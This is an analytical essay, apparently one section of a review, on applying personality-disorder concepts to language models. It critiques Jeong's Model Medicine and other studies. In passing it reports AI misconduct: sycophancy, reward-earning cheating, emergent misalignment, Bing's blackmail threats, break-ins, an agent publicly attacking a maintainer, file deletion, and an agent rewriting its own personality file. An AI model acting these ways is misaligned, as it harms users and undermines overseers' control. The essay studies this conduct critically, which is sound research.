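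Criterion A of the AMPD assesses impairment in identity, self-direction, empathy and intimacy. Empathy carries over best, because a judge can check from a transcript whether a model recognised that a user was upset. The standard for intimacy is partly reversed in a model. A person who never wants a lasting, close relationship may be impaired, but Qwen's promise to stay forever with an isolated user was harmful because it offered one. Self-direction has a similar problem, since many developers don't want a model to pursue goals of its own. An assistant should have a steady identity, but it should also be able to write convincingly as a murderer when a novelist asks. A sensible measure of impairment in a model would assess how well it does its job, which is not what Criterion A measures in people.

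A personality disorder also has to be pervasive, meaning it appears across many kinds of situation. Emergent misalignment fits this well, because training on insecure code changed answers on unrelated subjects. The break-ins by Claude Mythos 5 were dangerous but not pervasive, because they depended on one unusual situation. Behaviour may also depend on the language of the conversation. One of Jeong's M-CARE case reports describes a Llama model that behaved categorically differently in English and Korean.

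Inflexible people repeat a pattern even when it harms them. Language models often have the opposite fault, because one sentence of instructions can reverse their behavior. A model's consistency is also ambiguous. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) describes a model that made the same predictions through 30 trials that each included a disturbance. Jeong points out that this apparent robustness would be rigidity if a disturbance contained new information that should have changed the answer.

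A harmful persona resembles a stable trait only if it persists beyond the conversation in which it appeared. Psychiatry has a precedent for this distinction. In 1958 the psychiatrist Connell described 42 patients whose amphetamine psychosis looked just like paranoid schizophrenia. When later researchers produced the psychosis in volunteers, it faded within days of the last dose. Diagnostic manuals now separate drug-induced disorders from independent ones partly by whether they outlast the drug. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a similar test for models, starting a new conversation with nothing carried over. If the behaviour disappears, the text of the old conversation was causing it, as in persona drift. If it remains, it is in the weights, as in emergent misalignment.

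Agents that keep notes for themselves complicate this test. Jeong describes an agent called Hazel_OC whose personality file changed 14 times in 30 days. Its operator made two of the changes and the agent made the other 12, including one that deleted the phrase "eager to please". Every new conversation that loads the file starts with the altered character, although the weights never changed.

Requiring early onset helps clinicians separate long-standing personality from the effects of a later illness or event. They usually have to reconstruct the patient's past from the patient's own memory and from relatives. In *Whose Psychiatry Was Summoned?*, a response to Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, the forensic psychiatrist Fukui (2026) objects that the interviews had no developmental history, informants or follow-up to check the model's answers against. In psychodynamic work with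 humans, these checks make self-reports usable.

Researchers can, however, study onset better than clinicians can, because they can save copies of a model throughout its training and test each one. They can also compare a model with a copy that has a different history, whereas clinicians have no copy of a patient who had a different childhood. Schulz and Scheuber use as their baseline an identical copy that did not go through the training or conversation under study, so any reliable difference must come from that training or conversation.

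The traditional definition of personality disorder in DSM-5 requires distress or impairment in the person's own life. Nobody knows whether a model can be distressed, so safety researchers look at harm to users instead. This changes the purpose of a diagnosis from helping the patient to protecting other people. Diagnosis for that purpose is closer to forensic risk assessment, Fukui's own field, in which clinicians use a person's history and present condition to judge future conduct. A risk assessment can be useful without settling whether the person has a disorder, and a safety monitor can probably be useful in the same way.

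### What is a model's proper function?

The theorist Jerome Wakefield defines a disorder as a harmful dysfunction. Dysfunction means that something inside a person fails to do what evolution selected it to do, as when a heart fails to pump blood. What counts as harm depends on the society's values. A disorder requires both, so a ruthless businessman may do a lot of harm without having a disorder if nothing in him has failed.

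For language models, the closest equivalent of natural selection is training, which strengthens whatever predicts the text well or earns a reward. If training determines a model's functions, many harmful behaviours are not dysfunctions. A pretrained model that continues a villain's speech with a villainous line has predicted well. Training also selected for GPT-4o's sycophancy, and for cheating in models whose cheating earned rewards.

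The developer's intentions give a different answer, because OpenAI did not want a flatterer. By that standard, the sycophantic GPT-4o was faulty as a product. But a developer, a business that uses the model and the business's customers may want different things. If a shop instructs its chatbot to pressure customers and it does, it is working as the shop intended, though not as the customers would want.

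When a researcher deliberately induces a psychopathic persona by training, the resulting model is harmful, but nothing in it has failed. Emergent misalignment is a better candidate for harmful dysfunction, because the researchers trained the model to write insecure code and did not intend it to become hostile on other subjects. But calling that hostility a dysfunction still means judging the model by its developer's intentions, since the hostility could also be a normal side effect of how models generalise.

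The harm requirement is also hard to apply to machines. Schulz and Scheuber read Wakefield as requiring harm to the person who has the disorder, and they leave open whether a machine can be harmed. They therefore treat an induced state in a machine as at most a model of a human process, just as a rat can be a model of depression. A safety team can avoid the dispute by naming the standard that a behaviour violates, such as the developer's specification or the user's interests.

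### Which part would have the disorder?

A psychiatrist knows which person is being assessed, but it is less clear what to assess in the case of a language model. The candidates include the weights, a persona, the model together with its system prompt (the standing instructions a developer or business puts before every conversation), and a single conversation. Philosophers call this the individuation problem. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the proposed answers for minds. Because a trait has to belong to something, even someone who doubts that models have minds faces a version of the problem.

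A model's weights are a poor equivalent of the patient, because they are the same in every conversation but produce very different behaviour. The hardware is a poor equivalent too, since one chip can process many conversations at once and one conversation can move between data centres. Beckmann and Butlin think a single model's part in a single conversation is a better candidate, because the model carries information from word to word that isn't in the transcript. When Claude wrote a rhyming couplet, for example, a feature for the final word "rabbit" became active before the second line began and shaped the words leading up to the rhyme. If a service switched to another model halfway through the line, the new model would have only the transcript and might finish with a different rhyme.

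They also take seriously the idea that a persona is the right unit, either within one conversation or across all the conversations it appears in. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) discusses six ways of drawing the boundary, including around a whole lineage of model versions and around a model and its surrounding software.

The choice affects how long a fault lasts and how to repair it. The repairs in the table are suggestions.

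| Where the fault is | Example | Does it survive a new conversation? | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Emergent misalignment | Yes | Further training |
| System prompt or personality file | Hazel_OC's rewritten file | Yes, while the software loads the file | Edit the file and restrict access to it |
| One conversation | Llama's drift with a distressed user | No | A reminder or a new conversation |
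| Persona | A malicious character that recurs in several contexts | Whenever something brings it out | Training or steering against that character |

A tester who examines the wrong unit can miss the fault. Jeong gives the example of an agent and its subagent, a temporary helper, which run on the same weights but produce work of different quality. Scanning the weights could not explain the difference, which must come from their instructions, memory or tools.

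How a tester describes the thing being tested can also affect the result. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) cites experiments by Douglas and colleagues in which different framings of identity changed models' behaviour and self-reports. A questionnaire addressed to "you, the model" might therefore get different answers from one addressed to "you, in this conversation".

### Is it only role-play?

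Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds argue in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a chatbot has no true character behind the one it is playing. The conversation so far only makes some characters more plausible than others. They compare this to 20 questions, in which a person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a language model need not have chosen one. If the player gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers.

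On this view, antagonism belongs to the character and not to the model playing it. In February 2023, users reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened to blackmail one person and claimed to be in love with another. Training text contains many stories about rogue AIs and rejected lovers, so the chatbot could have been continuing stories of that kind. Shanahan and colleagues think it would be a mistake to infer that there is an agent behind the characters with plans of its own. A clinical description could still fit the character, but diagnosing the model would make as little sense as diagnosing an actor who plays Iago.

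The obvious reply is that an AI playing a character, unlike Iago, can send emails. Shanahan and colleagues accept that once a chatbot can affect the world through its users or software tools, there is much less difference between an agent that acts for itself and one that only plays such an agent. The attack on the matplotlib maintainer was public and named him, whether or not the agent was playing a part.

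More recent research also makes the characters look less fleeting. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that post-training brings out and refines one character, the assistant. Beckmann and Butlin think that both the assistant and the "evil" persona of emergent misalignment are stable enough to recognise in different contexts.

Gilg and colleagues studied an internal direction that tracks how much a model prefers a task. In the default assistant, the direction was strongly active for creative writing and weakly active for writing a phishing email. In the evil persona, it became strongly active for phishing. The preference therefore seems to belong to the persona, as the role-play view would suggest, but researchers can detect it inside the model. This makes it reasonable to score the persona for traits, while the weights determine which personas are easy to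 bring out.

### Why human norms and cut-offs do not transfer

It is unclear which population of language models should supply the norms. Many released models are variants of the same parent, so counting each one separately would overrepresent parents with many variants. One could weight the models by how much people use them, but the average would then shift with every popular release.

Jeong acknowledges this problem in *Model Medicine*. The main experiment compared four models with one another but never established what was normal for any of them. It can support the claim that Mistral 7B reacts more to its instructions than Claude Haiku does, but not the claim that Mistral reacts abnormally.

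Cut-offs have a similar problem. Researchers chose the threshold of 10 on the GAD-7 anxiety questionnaire by comparing people's scores with the diagnoses of clinicians who had interviewed them. No independent diagnosis exists for a model, so neither 10 nor any other threshold can be validated this way. A developer could instead find the score above which a particular model deceives users unacceptably often in tests. That cut-off would be useful, but it would apply only to that model, judge and set of tests, and the developer would have to recheck it after retraining.

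### Similar behaviour, different causes

Even in people, the same response can arise in different ways. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment in which Olsson and Phelps taught three groups to fear a face. One group received a shock after seeing the face, another watched somebody else receive one, and the third was only told to expect one. All three groups reacted with similar fear when the face was visible. When it appeared too briefly to be consciously seen, only the first two groups reacted.

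A language model has usually been trained on descriptions of the response being tested. In 2025, Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a clinical anxiety questionnaire. GPT-4's score rose after prompts containing accounts of traumatic events and fell partway back after a relaxation text. The training data contains many descriptions of how people feel after trauma and after relaxation, so the changes in score may reflect those descriptions rather than anxiety and its successful treatment.

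To test this explanation, Schulz and Scheuber asked three models from other developers what a person would score after reading each text. The models correctly predicted the direction and approximate size of both changes. The original experiment therefore can't distinguish an anxiety-like state in GPT-4 from GPT-4 continuing a familiar kind of text. It also doesn't show that GPT-4 lacked such a state, because a model that had one would have given the same answers.

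It is equally uncertain whether the apparent treatment works. In a study by Wekenborg and colleagues, a mindfulness exercise lowered models' ratings of emotions that the researchers had induced. It also lowered ratings by more than half in models where the researchers had induced no emotion. Doctors would doubt a questionnaire if a drug lowered healthy volunteers' symptom scores this much, and the same doubt applies to the models' ratings.

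Schulz and Scheuber propose comparing a model that has a persona trained into its weights with a "told copy", which is the model from before training with the training examples in its prompt. If the told copy changes in the same way as the trained model, the experiment can't show that training did more than a description would have done. Researchers could try this with the questionnaire answers that Lulla and colleagues used to induce the Dark Triad.

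None of the 43 studies that Schulz and Scheuber audited used a told copy or a forecast like theirs. Most applied psychiatric terms to a machine. The audit relied on a language model to code the studies, though a second model from another company gave the same main classification for 41 of them.

Remedies that sound sensible can also backfire. When Fukui tested different ethical instructions on four models in groups of agents, the bare instruction "Act ethically" produced the highest scores on an index of dissociation, which Fukui defines by patterns in the output, not by any inner state. Instructions that explained the reasons did less harm. A therapist might expect explanations to help people too, but this similarity doesn't show that explanations work the same way in models and people.

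### Model Medicine and the line between trait and disorder

In *Model Medicine* (March 2026), Jeong, a physician, proposes a clinical discipline for AI, with its own anatomy, diagnosis and treatment. Its most relevant idea is that an unusual trait is not by itself a disorder. The idea came from a misdiagnosis in an experiment where models had to trade and manage resources to survive in a simulated economy. Mistral 7B survived 95% of the time when told to be a citizen but only 15% when told to be a merchant, and it kept making elaborate speeches while its resources ran out. Jeong first diagnosed a disorder in which the model's instructions conflicted with its dispositions.

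Jeong later compared the simulation to a treadmill test. An irregular heartbeat under extreme exertion is real, but a cardiologist would not diagnose heart disease from that alone. Jeong therefore reclassified Mistral's behaviour as a trait with a note about its vulnerabilities, and set four conditions that a trait must meet to count as a disorder. However, *Model Medicine* contains two different lists of these conditions.

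| First list | Second list |
|---|---|
| Impairment exceeds a threshold | The pattern measurably reduces task performance |
| The pattern persists outside the situation that triggered it | The pattern appears in diverse contexts |
| The model cannot correct itself once the stress ends | The model cannot adjust the pattern to the situation |
| The pattern departs from the model's own baseline | No equivalent |
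| No equivalent | The pattern harms users, systems or other agents |

A model that has manipulated its users since its release has not departed from its own baseline, so it could have a disorder under the second list but not the first. Both lists also require impairment, but a skilled manipulator might perform its tasks very well.

The evidence behind the reclassification is thin. Jeong reports no new observations of Mistral in ordinary use, so the change rests on the treadmill argument. *Model Medicine* also still names the same Mistral results as the leading example of the disorder that Jeong had withdrawn. Jeong defines one of the main statistics, an index of sensitivity to personas, as the difference between the best and worst survival rates, which here would be 80 percentage points, but reports a value of 950. Jeong acknowledges many of the other weaknesses, including that the proposed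 temperament test has not been validated and that the simulation should count only as case-report evidence.

The distinction between trait and disorder is still useful for interpreting stress tests, but it could make a safety team wait too long. Jeong reserves "confirmed disorder" for patterns that have caused impairment and harm in unrestricted use. If a model has hacking tools, its developer would want to act on the vulnerability before it causes harm. Cardiologists similarly use treadmill tests to find patients who need treatment before they have a heart attack.

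### M-CARE and classification by mechanism

M-CARE, Jeong's collection of 20 case reports, groups problems by presumed cause rather than visible behaviour. The largest group contains seven cases that Jeong attributes to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Jeong thinks this training teaches models to avoid whatever looks incompetent or disagreeable, such as asking questions or admitting doubt.

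In one case, Hazel_OC received 76 ambiguous instructions over 30 days, asked no clarifying questions, and interpreted 54% of the instructions correctly. In a person, never asking might suggest grandiosity or a fear of looking foolish. Jeong reports that an explicit rule about when to ask eliminated rework over the next ten days.

All these figures come from the agent's own account. Even if they are accurate, they don't show that the training caused the behaviour, because nobody compared the model with a version from before that training. The case also weakens the main argument for classifying by mechanism, which is that the cause should determine the treatment. Jeong places the cause in the weights and says that changing the instructions alone can therefore only relieve the symptoms. But changing the instructions apparently solved the problem.

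The strongest case is the controlled experiment in which two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 played a repeated game of cooperation and betrayal. The model cooperated less under competitive instructions, and the instructions must have caused the change because nothing else differed. There were only ten matches in each condition, and no other research group has repeated the experiment.

Jeong extended the experiment to four more games and ranked them by how strongly instructions changed the models' behaviour, on an index from 0 to 1. The index fell from 0.75 in the cooperation game to 0.10 in chess, which Jeong attributes partly to the model's greater knowledge of chess. But the raw changes were almost identical in Avalon (0.22), Codenames (0.22) and chess (0.24), and Jeong rescaled them to 0.58, 0.35 and 0.10. Jeong does not explain the rescaling in the main text, and without it chess would rank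 slightly above the other two. Jeong warns that the distances between the scores are unreliable but maintains that the ranking is robust.

Mechanisms are worth knowing, but M-CARE mostly proposes them without establishing them. Its fifth category has no common mechanism because it combines stress tests, measurement problems and unusual cases. Jeong calls the scheme a working hypothesis and warns that several of the conditions found in Hazel_OC could be parts of a single pattern. The same problem of overlap led clinicians to move from categories to dimensions.

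### The risks and uses of clinical words

"Narcissistic" and "borderline" describe conditions that real people have, so a safety researcher who calls a hostile model borderline associates these people with deliberate malice. This is especially unfair for traits that mainly hurt the person who has them. If a report on a chatbot that deleted files includes detachment and negative affectivity in a list of harmful personas, it could suggest that withdrawn or anxious people are dangerous.

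The evidence that using clinical terms for AI personas could stigmatise patients is indirect. Drożdż and colleagues warn that a model that avoids stigmatising labels could play down patients' real symptoms and delay treatment. They also note that writers increasingly treat borderline disorder as a clinical condition rather than an insult. Using the term for misbehaving software would work against that change. Dimensional terms such as "antagonism" do less damage, because everybody has the trait to some degree and a high score does not single out a group of patients.

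Clinical words can also suggest an inner life that may not exist. "Anxious" invites sympathy for a model, and "psychopathic" suggests that it means to do harm. Shanahan and colleagues warn that users who believe a chatbot has humanlike feelings are open to emotional manipulation. A diagnosis can also distract from the people responsible. Saying that GPT-4o "had" a sycophancy disorder makes it easier to forget that OpenAI chose the training that made the model sycophantic.

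Describing AI in clinical terms might also affect the models themselves. Marks and colleagues recommend adding positive examples of AI characters to training data, because models learn their personas from such text. If that is right, a large literature about psychopathic AI could make harmful personas more likely, although experiments on this have so far been inconclusive.

The main defence of clinical words is that they are short and people understand them. Shanahan and colleagues point out that more exact substitutes often make prose clumsy. Marks and colleagues go further and recommend reasoning about an assistant's psychology in human terms, because they think the assistant behaves roughly like a character in a story. "Manipulative but not impulsive" gives an engineer a fairly clear idea of what to look for, as long as the traits predict the behaviour.

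Some clinical vocabularies require more assumptions about inner processes than others. The psychiatrist who assessed Claude Mythos Preview described a compulsion to perform, which explains the behaviour by an inner conflict. Fukui shows that the same observation could be described as perfectionism with sensitivity to rejection in the terms of the diagnostic manuals, or explained in cognitive therapy by a belief that one's worth depends on competence. Fukui suggests that the manuals' descriptive terms may suit AI because they stay close to what people can observe while the underlying processes remain uncertain. Other people can check the claim that "these replies scored high on deceitfulness under this system prompt", unlike the claim that "the model is a psychopath".
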